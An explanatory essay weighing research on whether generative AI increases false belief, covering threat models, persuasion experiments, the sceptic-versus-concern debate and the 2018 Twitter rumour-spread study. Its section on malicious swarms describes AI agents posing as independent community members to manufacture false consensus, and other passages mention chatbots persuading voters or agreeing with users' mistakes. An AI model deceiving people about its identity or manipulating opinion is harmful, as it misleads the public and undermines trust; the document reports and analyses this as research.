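# How strong is the evidence that AI damages what people believe?

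## What the arguments claim and what would have to be true

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. When it reached the general public in 2022 and 2023, journalists, politicians and some leading AI researchers warned that the tools would fill the internet with falsehoods, talk people into things, and eventually leave nobody able to tell what is true.

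After the 2016 US presidential election, many researchers in political science, psychology and computer science began to study false stories on social media. Many of the methods that scholars now apply to AI come from that work, as do some of the disagreements, including one about how to define the subject.

### What counts as misinformation, and as seeing it

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Experts disagree about whether misinformation can be deliberate. For *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academic experts to define the term. The most popular answer, with 43%, was false and misleading information, but another 30% wanted to add that people spread it unintentionally.

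The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition of misinformation, because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim and is very hard to establish once many people have passed the claim on. It also leaves out harm, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm misinformation does. That seems right for anyone who wants to measure the harm, since a definition that included it would assume from the start that misinformation is harmful.

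The word "misleading" matters here because it covers content that isn't outright false. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which an AI-generated copy of his opponent, James Talarico, delivers remarks that Talarico really made, but with some of the wording changed and some of the context removed. A researcher who counts only outright falsehoods might not count that ad.

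Exposure means that content appeared on someone's screen. The person may not have read it, let alone believed it. Researchers often cannot get exposure data, so they count likes, shares and comments instead. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, warn against this because people mostly read in private but choose what others see them share.

Prevalence is the share of a given set of content that is false, so it depends heavily on which content is counted. Suppose a user scrolls past 1,000 posts in a week, of which 100 are news and 5 are false news. Misinformation makes up 5% of this user's news and 0.5% of the feed, and an even smaller share if the count includes an evening of television. Few researchers can check every article, so most rate whole outlets. They count visits to untrustworthy sources, meaning sites, pages or accounts that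 researchers or raters such as the company NewsGuard judge to publish false content repeatedly. This method counts true articles from untrustworthy sources as false and misses false articles from other sources.

### Five threat models

A threat model specifies how AI would cause harm, including who does what, to whom, and by which steps. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, sorted the published warnings into four arguments, about the quantity of misinformation, its quality, its tailoring to individuals, and unintended errors. Widening tailoring to include whole conversations, and adding a separate category for the fear that people will stop believing anything, gives five threat models.

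The argument about mass production is that AI makes false articles, posts and clips so cheap to produce that a government or a fraudster can put out far more of them, until they drown out the truth or leave people confused. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) covers videos against Talarico and another Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown. A Clemson University researcher thinks they are probably the work of Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris in 2024. Two videos are too few to drown out the truth, but the argument is about this sort of operator, which comes back at the next election with new material.

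The argument about convincing fakes requires only one good forgery that people take for a record of something that happened, not a large number of them. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes an ad in the 2026 US midterm campaign that showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing over a board game whose cards read "Death to America", along with a fabricated family photograph. The ad did carry a notice that AI had helped to make it.

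A campaign could use a chatbot, a program that converses in writing, to change voters' minds by answering each person's particular objections, with millions of voters at once. The chatbot would not have to write anything false. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried the first step of such a campaign by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a bot.

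Unreliable assistants can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. A person may ask an ordinary chatbot an everyday question and get a fluent wrong answer, or the chatbot may agree with a mistake the person had already made. For example, a voter might ask when registration closes, get a date one week too late, and miss the deadline.

The argument about general distrust of information is that once people know AI can fake anything, they may stop believing genuine evidence. Anyone caught on film can then call the film a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told reporters that AI had made a video of things flying out of a White House window, though his press team had seemed to confirm the video hours earlier (Newsday, 2025). According to eWeek's *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real*, he added that if something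 really bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI."

### The chain from exposure to action

Apart from general distrust, all of these models need the same five things to be true:

1. People are exposed to the content.
2. Exposure changes what they believe.
3. The change lasts.
4. The change affects what they do.
5. It would not have happened without AI.

Psychologists have long thought of persuasion as a series of steps. William McGuire counted twelve, from exposure through attention, comprehension and memory to behaviour and what follows it, and held that a person must pass every earlier step to reach a later one. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* gives the example of a campaign that fails because everyone notices it but nobody understands it. The political scientist John Zaller used two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting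 it. Chen and colleagues revived Zaller's version because they thought research on AI persuasion had concentrated on acceptance and mostly ignored how hard it is to get voters to listen.

That trouble varies widely across the models. A network that posts false videos has to compete with everything else on the screen. A political chatbot has a harder task still, because people must agree to talk to it. An assistant that gives wrong answers hardly faces the problem, because its users choose to ask it a question and are presumably ready to believe the reply.

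How long a change in belief must last to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A false belief about a candidate affects a vote only if the voter still holds it on polling day, while a wrong registration date causes harm as soon as the voter relies on it.

Researchers distinguish attitude outcomes, which are what people say they think, from behavioural outcomes, which are what people do, such as signing a petition. Someone who regards a false belief as damage in itself doesn't need to show that it leads to action. The National Academies committee leans towards this view, since it presumes that misinformation is at least minimally harmful because it can leave a person with a false understanding of the world. Anyone who warns about election results or vaccination rates also has to show that false beliefs change what people do.

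The last requirement is the easiest to forget. Budak and colleagues illustrate it with the yellow vest protests in France, which the press described as a creation of Facebook. The protesters did organise there, but France has a long history of street protest, so the question is whether the protests were larger or more violent than they would have been without Facebook. The same question applies to Storm-1516. The network was already putting out clips in 2024, and Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, told the reporters that the video against Brown was a "fairly low-tech fake". That video might well have been made in much the same form without AI. Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier emphasise this point.

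The argument about general distrust doesn't depend on most of the chain, because nobody has to see a fake. Hearing about deepfakes often enough may make a person doubt a genuine video. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that the main harm is bad actors dismissing real material, not people being duped. People can also dismiss real material by mistake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) dealt with a genuine video of the actor that a Community Note on X had called fake. Users of X write and rate these notes, which the site attaches to posts as corrections. Budak and colleagues allow that alarm about misinformation could itself add to the distrust. The argument still depends on what would have happened without AI. By 2017 Trump was already questioning whether the "Access Hollywood" recording of him was authentic, well before lifelike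 AI video was widely available.

### An invented calculation

The first three links can be multiplied together:

average lasting shift = share exposed × shift among the exposed × fraction that lasts

As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 million adults, 5% of them see a message, support for some policy rises by 2 percentage points among those who see it, and a third of that rise lasts. Then 500,000 people see the message, 10,000 more of them support the policy, and about 3,300 of those still do later. The average lasting shift across all adults is 0.05 × 2 × 1/3, or about 0.03 percentage points.

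If the same message reached 60% of adults, with the same 2-point effect on those who saw it, 6 million people would see it, 120,000 would be persuaded and 40,000 would stay persuaded. The average lasting shift would be 0.4 points, twelve times as large as before. At 5% exposure, doubling the message's effect to 4 points would produce an average lasting shift of only 0.07 points, and matching the 0.4 would require an effect of 24 points. Reach matters as much as persuasive power, so a study that measures only one of them cannot establish the total effect.

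Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand based a study on this logic, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). They used survey answers to predict how persuasive each of about 13,000 vaccine-related links on Facebook would be. MIT Sloan reports that they then combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link.

The calculation assumes that the 2-point shift applies to the people who would actually see the message, but an experiment on paid volunteers measures only the shift among those volunteers. If the 5% went looking for the message because they already agreed with it, the true shift may be close to zero. If they are unusually suggestible, or see such messages every day, it may be much larger. An average can also hide important harms. A very close election would be decided by 3,300 votes, and a handful of people moved to violence would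 not show up in the figure. The calculation also leaves out the last two links. Some of the 3,300 will never act on their new opinion, and ordinary leaflets might have won over some of the others.

### Percentage points and standardised effect sizes

A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points. It has also risen by 10%, since 4 is a tenth of 40, and a headline writer may prefer that number because it is larger.

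Many studies ask people to answer on a scale, but the scales differ. A standardised effect size makes their results comparable by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of the answers, usually the standard deviation. If one group averages 55 on a 100-point scale, the other averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, the effect size is 5/25, or 0.2. A difference of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also an effect size of 0.2.

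Neither unit converts directly into the other. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale and also counted the share of people who gave a policy any support. Someone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" raises the average but doesn't change the share of supporters.

### Which evidence can test which link

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, randomly assign them content, and then question them. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the content. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues had some participants talk about immigration with a chatbot, showed others a video of a human advocate, and showed the rest a video on an unrelated subject. Comparing the chatbot group with the unrelated-video group tests whether the chatbot changes minds at all. Comparing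 it with the human-advocate group tests whether AI adds anything to what campaigns can already do. A second round of questions five weeks later tests whether the change lasts. This design cannot test exposure, meaning whether people would come across such content on their own, because the researchers supply it.

A field experiment randomly changes what people encounter in daily life and measures the result. In one that Budak and colleagues describe, consenting Facebook and Instagram users had a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. Budak and colleagues consider field experiments the best way to estimate the causal effects of social media. However, these experiments are hard to arrange, often need a platform's cooperation, and need very large samples because small effects spread over daily life are easy to miss.

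The other kinds of evidence don't involve random assignment. Some researchers trace cascades, each consisting of an original post and all the reposts that descend from it. Others collect logs of what people see, examine records of past elections, or ask chatbots questions and grade the answers.

| Kind of evidence | Link it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None directly; it predicts which links should be weak | Whether the prediction holds |
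| Records of how stories spread | Exposure, roughly, through reposts | Who read the story, and who believed it |
| Logs of what people see | Exposure | Any effect on belief |
| Survey experiments with content or chatbots | Belief; duration, with a follow-up; AI's added effect, with a human comparison | Whether people would meet the content in ordinary life |
| Field experiments | Exposure, belief and action together | Small effects, other platforms, other years |
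| Records of elections and influence operations | Who used AI, and sometimes how many people saw the result | Whether it changed any votes |
| Tests of everyday chatbot answers | How often a user would meet an error | Whether users believe the error and act on it |

To measure general distrust, researchers have to show people genuine material as well as fakes and ask which they believe. If people grew more doubtful only of the fakes, that would be good news. The harm in this threat model appears only if they also believe the genuine material less.

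## The dispute over whether cheaper false content means more false belief

The warnings about mass production, convincing fakes and tailored persuasion usually arrive as a single argument: AI makes false content more plentiful, better made and more personal, so more people will believe false things. The conclusion sounds almost automatic, but it needs most of these premises:

1. AI makes false content so cheap that people who want to mislead others will produce much more of it.
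2. The extra content finds an audience, and doesn't just take readers away from older falsehoods.
3. AI makes each item more convincing than the rumours and forgeries people could already make.
4. AI can fit an item to the person who sees it, which makes it more convincing still.
5. Accurate sources gain less from AI than inaccurate ones do.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI lowers the cost of producing false content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

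Finding an audience for false content is harder than producing it. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* compares false stories to lottery tickets, because anyone who buys enough tickets will eventually win. If, for illustration, each fake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking off, a producer who makes 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. This calculation assumes that adding more fakes doesn't change the odds for each one. But if the public only has time for so many sensational stories, making ten times as many may cut each one's chance to a tenth, and the producer gains nothing. Much of the dispute about quantity is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. The Brookings article also notes that foreign campaigns used to be full of grammatical errors, which AI can remove, and it calls for rigorous tests of both the reach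 and the persuasiveness of AI content.

### Why surveys of concern don't settle it

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second at 79%, ahead of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, at 73%.

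In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 90.4% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4% about their effect on election results. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content. *Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation* (Lewandowsky, 2024) reports that nearly 1,500 experts in a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the following two years.

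None of this is evidence of harm. Grace and colleagues warn that their results can't separate respondents who thought a scenario likely from those who thought it disastrous. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that public debate collapses might reasonably tick "extreme". The question also covered the next thirty years, so we can learn little from the answers about what AI has done so far.

AI researchers know how the models work, but settling this dispute requires knowing how people choose what to read and whom to believe. Altay, Berriche and colleagues surveyed misinformation experts, who saw partisanship and identity as key reasons people believe and share misinformation and thought a lack of reliable information played a negligible part.

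Ordinary respondents think that others are more easily influenced by the media than they are themselves, a bias psychologists have documented and call the "third-person effect". A figure of 90% could therefore reflect worry about other people's gullibility, even if most people are not very gullible. People are also poor judges of how much misinformation there is. Budak and colleagues report that Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but in most of the studies reviewed, the share from untrustworthy sources was below a tenth.

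Such surveys are more useful for studying general distrust, because worry may itself be part of that problem. In the British survey, 92.1% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes would increase distrust in information.

### The sceptics' reply

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier call the fears overblown, and they attack quantity, quality and personalisation separately.

Skeptics argue that extra false content won't necessarily find an audience. More supply leads to more consumption only if people want misinformation that they can't get, or if it is scarce, and they see no sign of either. Misinformation is already free, easy to find and mostly unread. The people who read a lot of it have the same access as everyone else but are more partisan or trust institutions less. Skeptics also point to conspiracy theories, which are available online everywhere but are more popular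 in more corrupt countries. On this view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and AI increases neither that demand nor the time people have to read.

This argument is strong for people who look for falsehoods, but weaker for people who look for something else, such as news of an earthquake, and find a fake among the results. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in "data voids", subjects on which little other information is available, though they doubt that it would outperform authentic material even there. This exception may be large, since many breaking stories and local elections probably begin as data voids.

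They answer the argument about quality by saying that crude fakes already work. Photoshop has existed for decades, and fact-checkers have more trouble with real pictures in a false context, or with simple tricks such as cropping, than with deepfakes. If producers rarely bother with the polish already available to them, a lack of polish may not be what limits them. Polish may even make a fake less convincing, because a slick video can look less authentic than a shaky one. But the popularity of crude fakes shows only that producers find them good enough, and a better fake might still fool more people.

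Simon, Altay and Mercier also challenge the assumption that AI favours falsehood, since journalists can use it too. They estimate that, because people read much more reliable news than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to offset the gain for reliable news. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI made reliable articles 10% more appealing, they might read five more, and misleading articles would have to become 500% more appealing to gain as many. The arithmetic is right, but it treats a true article as cancelling out a false one, and five good articles about the economy don't help a voter who has just read the wrong polling date.

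A personalised message must still reach the person it was made for. Generative AI writes the message, but advertising systems and social networks deliver it, and the cost of reaching people is the bottleneck. Many recipients also ignore the message. The evidence on matching political advertisements to personality showed small effects at best, which varied with the context. A further argument, that language models held no direct information about their users, depended on the products of 2023 and was likely to become outdated sooner than the others.

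In a footnote to the same article, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered whether chatbots could pose as people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, but they called this entirely speculative and left it out. Two years later, Simon and Altay included relationships between people and AI in their list of arguments to answer. They also accepted growing evidence that conversations with chatbots change opinions, but cautioned that the participants were paid to take part.

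Their broader position hardly changed. They hold that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections didn't appear. They also argue that most people get political news from a few familiar sources, and that most of those sources would be ruined if they were caught using AI to mislead. On their view, a large number of fakes from unknown accounts shouldn't confuse people who don't pay attention to such accounts.

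### Three misperceptions about social media

The sceptics' claim that most people see little misinformation rests on older research, which Budak and colleagues reviewed in *Nature* in June 2024.

"Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation" (2024) finds that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that a narrow fringe with strong reasons to seek it out accounts for much of that exposure. Commentators often overstate exposure by leaving out the total amount of content people see. Facebook's estimate that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election became famous, but few people heard that those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds.

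Budak and colleagues also dispute the common belief that algorithms are mainly responsible for this exposure. They read the evidence as showing that, on average, recommendations push users towards more moderate content, and offer extreme content mostly to those who have already looked for it.

The remaining misperception is that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. Social media spread during the same years those problems grew, but much of the research designed to test cause and effect doesn't support the link.

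The review is limited as evidence about AI because most of its data come from between 2016 and 2021, before the public had the new AI tools. Low average consumption is also compatible with serious harm among the heaviest consumers. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this and want platforms held accountable for the small groups in which consumption is highest. If AI gave those groups more false content, or content that suited them better, the average might barely move. Sceptics have to assume that these readers already have as much false content as they want.

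### The case that misinformation does matter

In the same issue of *Nature*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. They accuse those who speak of a "moral panic" of reading the evidence selectively. Their main example is the 2020 US presidential election. In July 2023, almost 40% of Americans and almost 70% of Republicans still denied that the result was legitimate, and poll workers and their families had become the targets of hate campaigns. They add that repetition makes false claims more believable and that corrections only partly undo the damage. They also argue that false claims can influence people indirectly, by building a political story into which later claims fit.

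The example shows that a false belief can be common and harmful in a country where few people visit untrustworthy websites. It is weaker evidence that making false content cheaper increases false belief. The claim of a stolen election spread before generative AI was widely available, and the defeated president backed it, so a shortage of material can't have been holding it back. Sceptics would attribute its spread to politicians' willingness to lie, which Simon and Altay consider a much more important factor than AI.

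The two camps have since argued more directly about causes. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) argued against the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agreed that nobody should ignore misinformation and that it shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. They denied that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, when many people are willing to believe and act on misinformation, the underlying problem is something like polarisation or mistrust. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs in both directions.

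A parent who distrusts doctors might read that vaccines cause autism. On Altay and Mercier's account, this parent would probably have refused the vaccine anyway and now has a reason to give. Tay and colleagues' account implies that the story may also deepen the distrust, making the next story easier to believe. A short experiment with one article could miss this feedback loop, which is a fair point in Tay and colleagues' favour but also makes their claim hard to refute. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) lists the extent to which misinformation affects real-world behaviour among the significant questions that remain. Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote that paper, also signed the reply to Altay and Mercier, so the sceptics aren't the only ones who are uncertain.

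Researchers who worry about false content have also broadened their claim. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from persuading people to eroding shared standards of truth. This claim is close to the argument about general distrust, and a researcher who only counts false beliefs wouldn't detect that erosion.

Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, object to the way both camps argue. They say yes-or-no debates about whether deepfakes threaten elections push people towards sweeping answers, and researchers would learn more by asking when and how misinformation affects particular communities. Diaspora communities, for instance, may face influence operations from both their old country and their new one. People also judge a claim by the stories they already believe, so experiments that test isolated false statements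 may leave out much of what makes such statements persuasive.

Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw object that Budak and colleagues' low figures depend on a narrow definition, which covers only false claims from unreliable "click-bait" sources. They argue that including hyperpartisan content from mainstream outlets would make the effects much larger. "Click-bait" is unfair, since the review covers studies based on fact-checkers' lists, NewsGuard ratings and extremist YouTube channels. But they are right that rating whole outlets misses misleading stories from reputable ones. Jennifer Allen, whose study of vaccine links on Facebook did count such stories, told reporters for a feature on the Pulitzer Center's website that they had a much larger overall effect than outright fake news because many more people saw them. Her finding supports a broader definition, but it also supports the sceptics' argument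 that the effect of false content depends on how many people see it.

### AI agents that pose as a crowd

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make the most developed recent case for worry, and it hardly depends on the volume of false articles. They warn about groups of AI agents, which are programs that can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. In a malicious swarm, the agents have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared aim while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

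Such agents would join existing communities, talk like their members, and endorse and repeat one another's views. A person in the group would see many apparently unconnected people agreeing. Because people often take their opinions from what their peers seem to think, the false majority could become a real one. The researchers call this synthetic consensus. Every statement the agents make might be true or a matter of taste, because the deception is about who is speaking.

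The harm comes from a loss of independence. Suppose 400 people each guess a number and are typically off by 20. If they guess independently, many of the errors cancel, and their average is typically off by 20/√400, or 1. If one operator writes all 400 guesses from the same mistaken opinion, the average is still off by about 20, but it seems just as reliable to an onlooker.

This gets around several of the sceptics' points. Members of a gardening group can encounter falsehoods there without looking for them, so low demand doesn't protect them. The operator doesn't need to buy advertisements to reach them, and they may trust other members more than they trust a news site. Some of the sceptics' points still apply. An artificial account has to win the attention of real people, and even a thousand accounts would reach only each other if nobody else followed them.

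Both camps cite the fake Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. A study found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to them, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Budak and colleagues see this as a typical case of content reaching the few who are already inclined to agree. Schroeder and colleagues see it as evidence of what human staff couldn't do, because people are expensive and slow to learn from their failures. AI could enlarge the audience if labour costs kept it small, but if few people were interested, AI would mostly give the same people more to read.

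Schroeder and his co-authors present the harms as conditional, and accept that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or relying on verified outlets. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They divide the use of AI in these operations into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct sets of distinct false identities. At the third, agents change their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals. They expect mixed teams to come first, with AI supplying volume and people supplying local knowledge and accounts that others already trust.

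They write about Africa, where both defences and attacks may be weaker. Models write less well in many African languages, which makes attacks harder, but automated moderation is also less effective in them. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people false content can reach directly. But those users include many of the journalists and officials whose posts supply material for radio programmes, so a false impression of public opinion could reach people who never saw it online. Sceptics can't easily dismiss this case, because Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and said that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

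### What data could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. The predictions below follow from each side's arguments, although neither side has put them so bluntly.

| Question | Sceptics should expect | Worried researchers should expect |
|---|---|---|
| As AI increases the supply of false content, does the audience grow? | Its share of people's attention stays about the same | Its share rises |
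| Who sees the extra content? | Mostly the same small, motivated groups | Also people who weren't looking for it |
| Does better production make people believe more? | Crude fakes do nearly as well | AI-made content convinces more people |
| Do artificial crowds change minds? | Rarely, because people rely on a few known sources | People overestimate support for a view and then move towards it |
| Would people act differently if they saw less misinformation? | Hardly, as long as they remain mistrustful | Yes, and some of the mistrust would ease |

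To answer the question about the audience, researchers need to know what people saw before and after AI became common, which a count of AI-made articles doesn't show. To test the effect of artificial crowds, they need instead to vary how many apparently independent accounts hold a view, then measure both what people think and what they believe others think. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose starting with simulations that compare centrally run accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams. A simulation can show which conditions matter, but the programmer decides how gullible the simulated people are.

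Even perfect data would not settle some other disagreements. Ecker and colleagues call misinformation a "nontrivial" part of the information environment and Budak and colleagues call exposure "low", but they could be describing the same 5%. Readers may disagree about whether a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper is misinformation or ordinary bad journalism. They may also disagree, because their values differ, about how much weight to give a severe harm to a few people against a slight one to millions. Swarms make misinformation harder to define, because an invented person who posts only true statements is still deceiving everyone in the group, and that deception would not show up in a count of false posts.

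## How far and how fast false stories spread

The modern claim that lies spread faster than the truth rests mostly on one 2018 study of Twitter (now X). The study predates public access to generative AI, but it matters for the argument about mass production. If people share false stories more readily than true ones, anyone who uses AI to produce more false stories has an advantage.

### Rumours on Twitter, 2006 to 2017

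Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people posted or retweeted stories more than 4.5 million times. They counted any factual claim as news, whoever made it, so a photograph with a false caption counted as well as a newspaper article. A story that ten people post independently produces ten cascades. The cascades came from 2,448 stories, of which 1,699 were false, 490 were true and 259 were a mixture.

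The verdicts came from six fact-checking websites, among them Snopes and PolitiFact. Each site has its own labels, such as PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire", so the researchers converted them to a five-point scale. They treated the bottom two points as false, the top two as true and the middle one as mixed. Sites that checked the same story agreed at least 95% of the time, and they disagreed only about whether to call a story mixed.

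To find the stories on Twitter, the researchers searched its archive for replies that linked to one of the six sites. Someone who replies to a post with a link to Snopes is usually saying that the claim is false, or occasionally that it is true. The researchers checked that the linked article dealt with the post, looked for other posts with the same picture, link or words, and collected all the retweets.

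They then measured each cascade in several ways. Size is the number of users who posted or retweeted the story. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of retweets, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one step. Structural virality is the average number of retweets separating any two users in the cascade. If nine people all retweet the original post directly, the cascade has a size of 10, a depth of 1, a breadth of 9 and a structural virality of 1.8. If each of the nine retweets the person before, the size is still 10, but the depth is 9, the breadth is 1 and the structural virality is about 3.7.

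False stories spread more than true ones on every measure and in every subject category, and the gap was widest in politics. True stories rarely involved more than 1,000 users, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely did, and the largest had 46,895. The totals in the study's supplement average about 43 users per false cascade and 8 per true one. These figures count only the people who passed a story on, and far more must have seen it.

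An average of 43 also misrepresents the typical false story. About two thirds of all the cascades were single posts that nobody retweeted. By the supplement's counts, 39% of false posts got at least one retweet, against 25% of true ones. Most false posts therefore did not spread, as sceptics would expect, and a small number that spread very widely raised the average, much as in Brookings' comparison with lottery tickets.

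Some posters have more followers than others, so Vosoughi and colleagues also estimated the odds of a retweet while holding constant the poster's following, activity, account age and verified status. The odds were 70% higher for a false post than for a true or mixed one. If true posts had a 10% chance of a retweet, similar false posts would have a chance of about 16%.

The most striking finding is that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, but it is also one of the least reliable. The largest true cascade in the data had 1,649 users, so the only true cascades in the comparison are those that ended between 1,500 and 1,649 users, and they had almost stopped spreading by the time they reached 1,500. Some false cascades grew to 10,000 users or more, and those pass 1,500 early, while many people are still sharing them.

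False stories spread further and faster than true ones even though the people who spread them had fewer followers, followed fewer people, used Twitter less and had joined more recently. To look for an explanation in the stories themselves, Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of what the accounts each user followed had posted in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those posts than true ones did. Replies to false stories also contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories contained more words associated with sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers don't claim that novelty causes retweets. If it does, AI may help producers of false stories less than one would think, because people can already make up surprising stories without it.

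Another possible explanation is bots, which are accounts run by software. Vosoughi and colleagues used a detection program to identify bots and removed them, 13% of the accounts, before the main analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false stories both spread further, by about the same proportion, so they concluded that people are responsible for the difference.

I would give more weight to the finding that false stories outpace true ones even without bots than to the claim that bots spread both equally.

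In one check they made the detection program so sensitive that it classed more than half of all accounts as bots. False stories still led, but by much less. Compared with the full data, average breadth (on a logarithmic scale) fell by 67% for false cascades and 49% for true ones. Accounts that looked even slightly automated had evidently contributed more to the spread of false stories than of true ones, although at that setting the program must also have excluded many humans. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* also reports that automated accounts spreading fake news were much more active than those spreading other news.

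### What fact-checkers choose to check

All these results cover only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine. Fact-checkers look for claims that are both doubtful and popular, so they usually check a true story only if it sounds false. They rarely check a report that the central bank has raised interest rates, for example, so that report stays out of the data however many people share it.

Vosoughi and colleagues compared false rumours with true rumours, meaning odd or disputed claims that turned out to be right. Their largest true cascade had 1,649 retweets, and anyone who used Twitter in those years will remember true announcements with many times more. It is hard to say which way this skews the result, because odd true stories probably spread better than routine news but worse than the biggest breaking news.

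The researchers knew that selection could be a problem, so they collected a second sample. They ran a rumour-detecting program on tweets from the second half of 2016 until it had flagged 300 stories, then discarded 131 that were not rumours or that a fact-checking site had already covered. Three students, working separately, investigated the remaining 169 and agreed on 90% of the cascades. False stories again spread further. About 27% of the false posts got at least one retweet, against 16% of the true ones, and the largest false cascade had 1,565 users, against 128 for the largest true one. This addresses the concern that the first result depended on which stories fact-checking sites choose to cover. The second sample still leaves out ordinary news, because the program was also designed to find rumours.

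Counting by cascade also hides how a true story can become widely known through many separate posts, without any one post spreading far. If 1,000 people hear something on television and each posts it, the data contain 1,000 small cascades and no large one. A greater share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. The overall result still holds, since the supplement's totals come to roughly 2,100 participants per false story and 400 per true one.

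An earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues found a different result on Facebook. Among about 4,000 rumours, true and false ones spread to similar depths, and true ones got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues reply in a note that the sample was smaller, that it missed the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. The last point is correct, but when most people say a story spread, they mean something close to the number of shares.

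Some studies compare false stories with their corrections instead of with true news. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* covers 60 million tweets from around the 2017 French presidential election. Fake stories got 27.3 shares each on average, almost four times the 7.1 for articles debunking them. This gap isn't surprising, because a correction interests mainly people who have heard the claim. All the fake stories together got only 4,888 shares, or about one in every 12,000 tweets.

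### Comparing cascades of the same size

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed Vosoughi and colleagues' data because the measures of spread depend on one another. A cascade of 5,000 users will almost certainly be both deeper and broader than a cascade of 5. If false cascades are larger for any reason, they will also be deeper and broader. The finding that false stories spread "farther, faster, deeper and more broadly" might therefore reflect a single difference rather than four separate ones.

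The researchers matched each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one that had reached the same number of users, and left out any cascade without a match, according to Orozco Camacho's presentation of the paper. When they compared the two groups again on depth, breadth, structural virality and speed, the differences almost entirely disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each spread to 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of retweets, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021).

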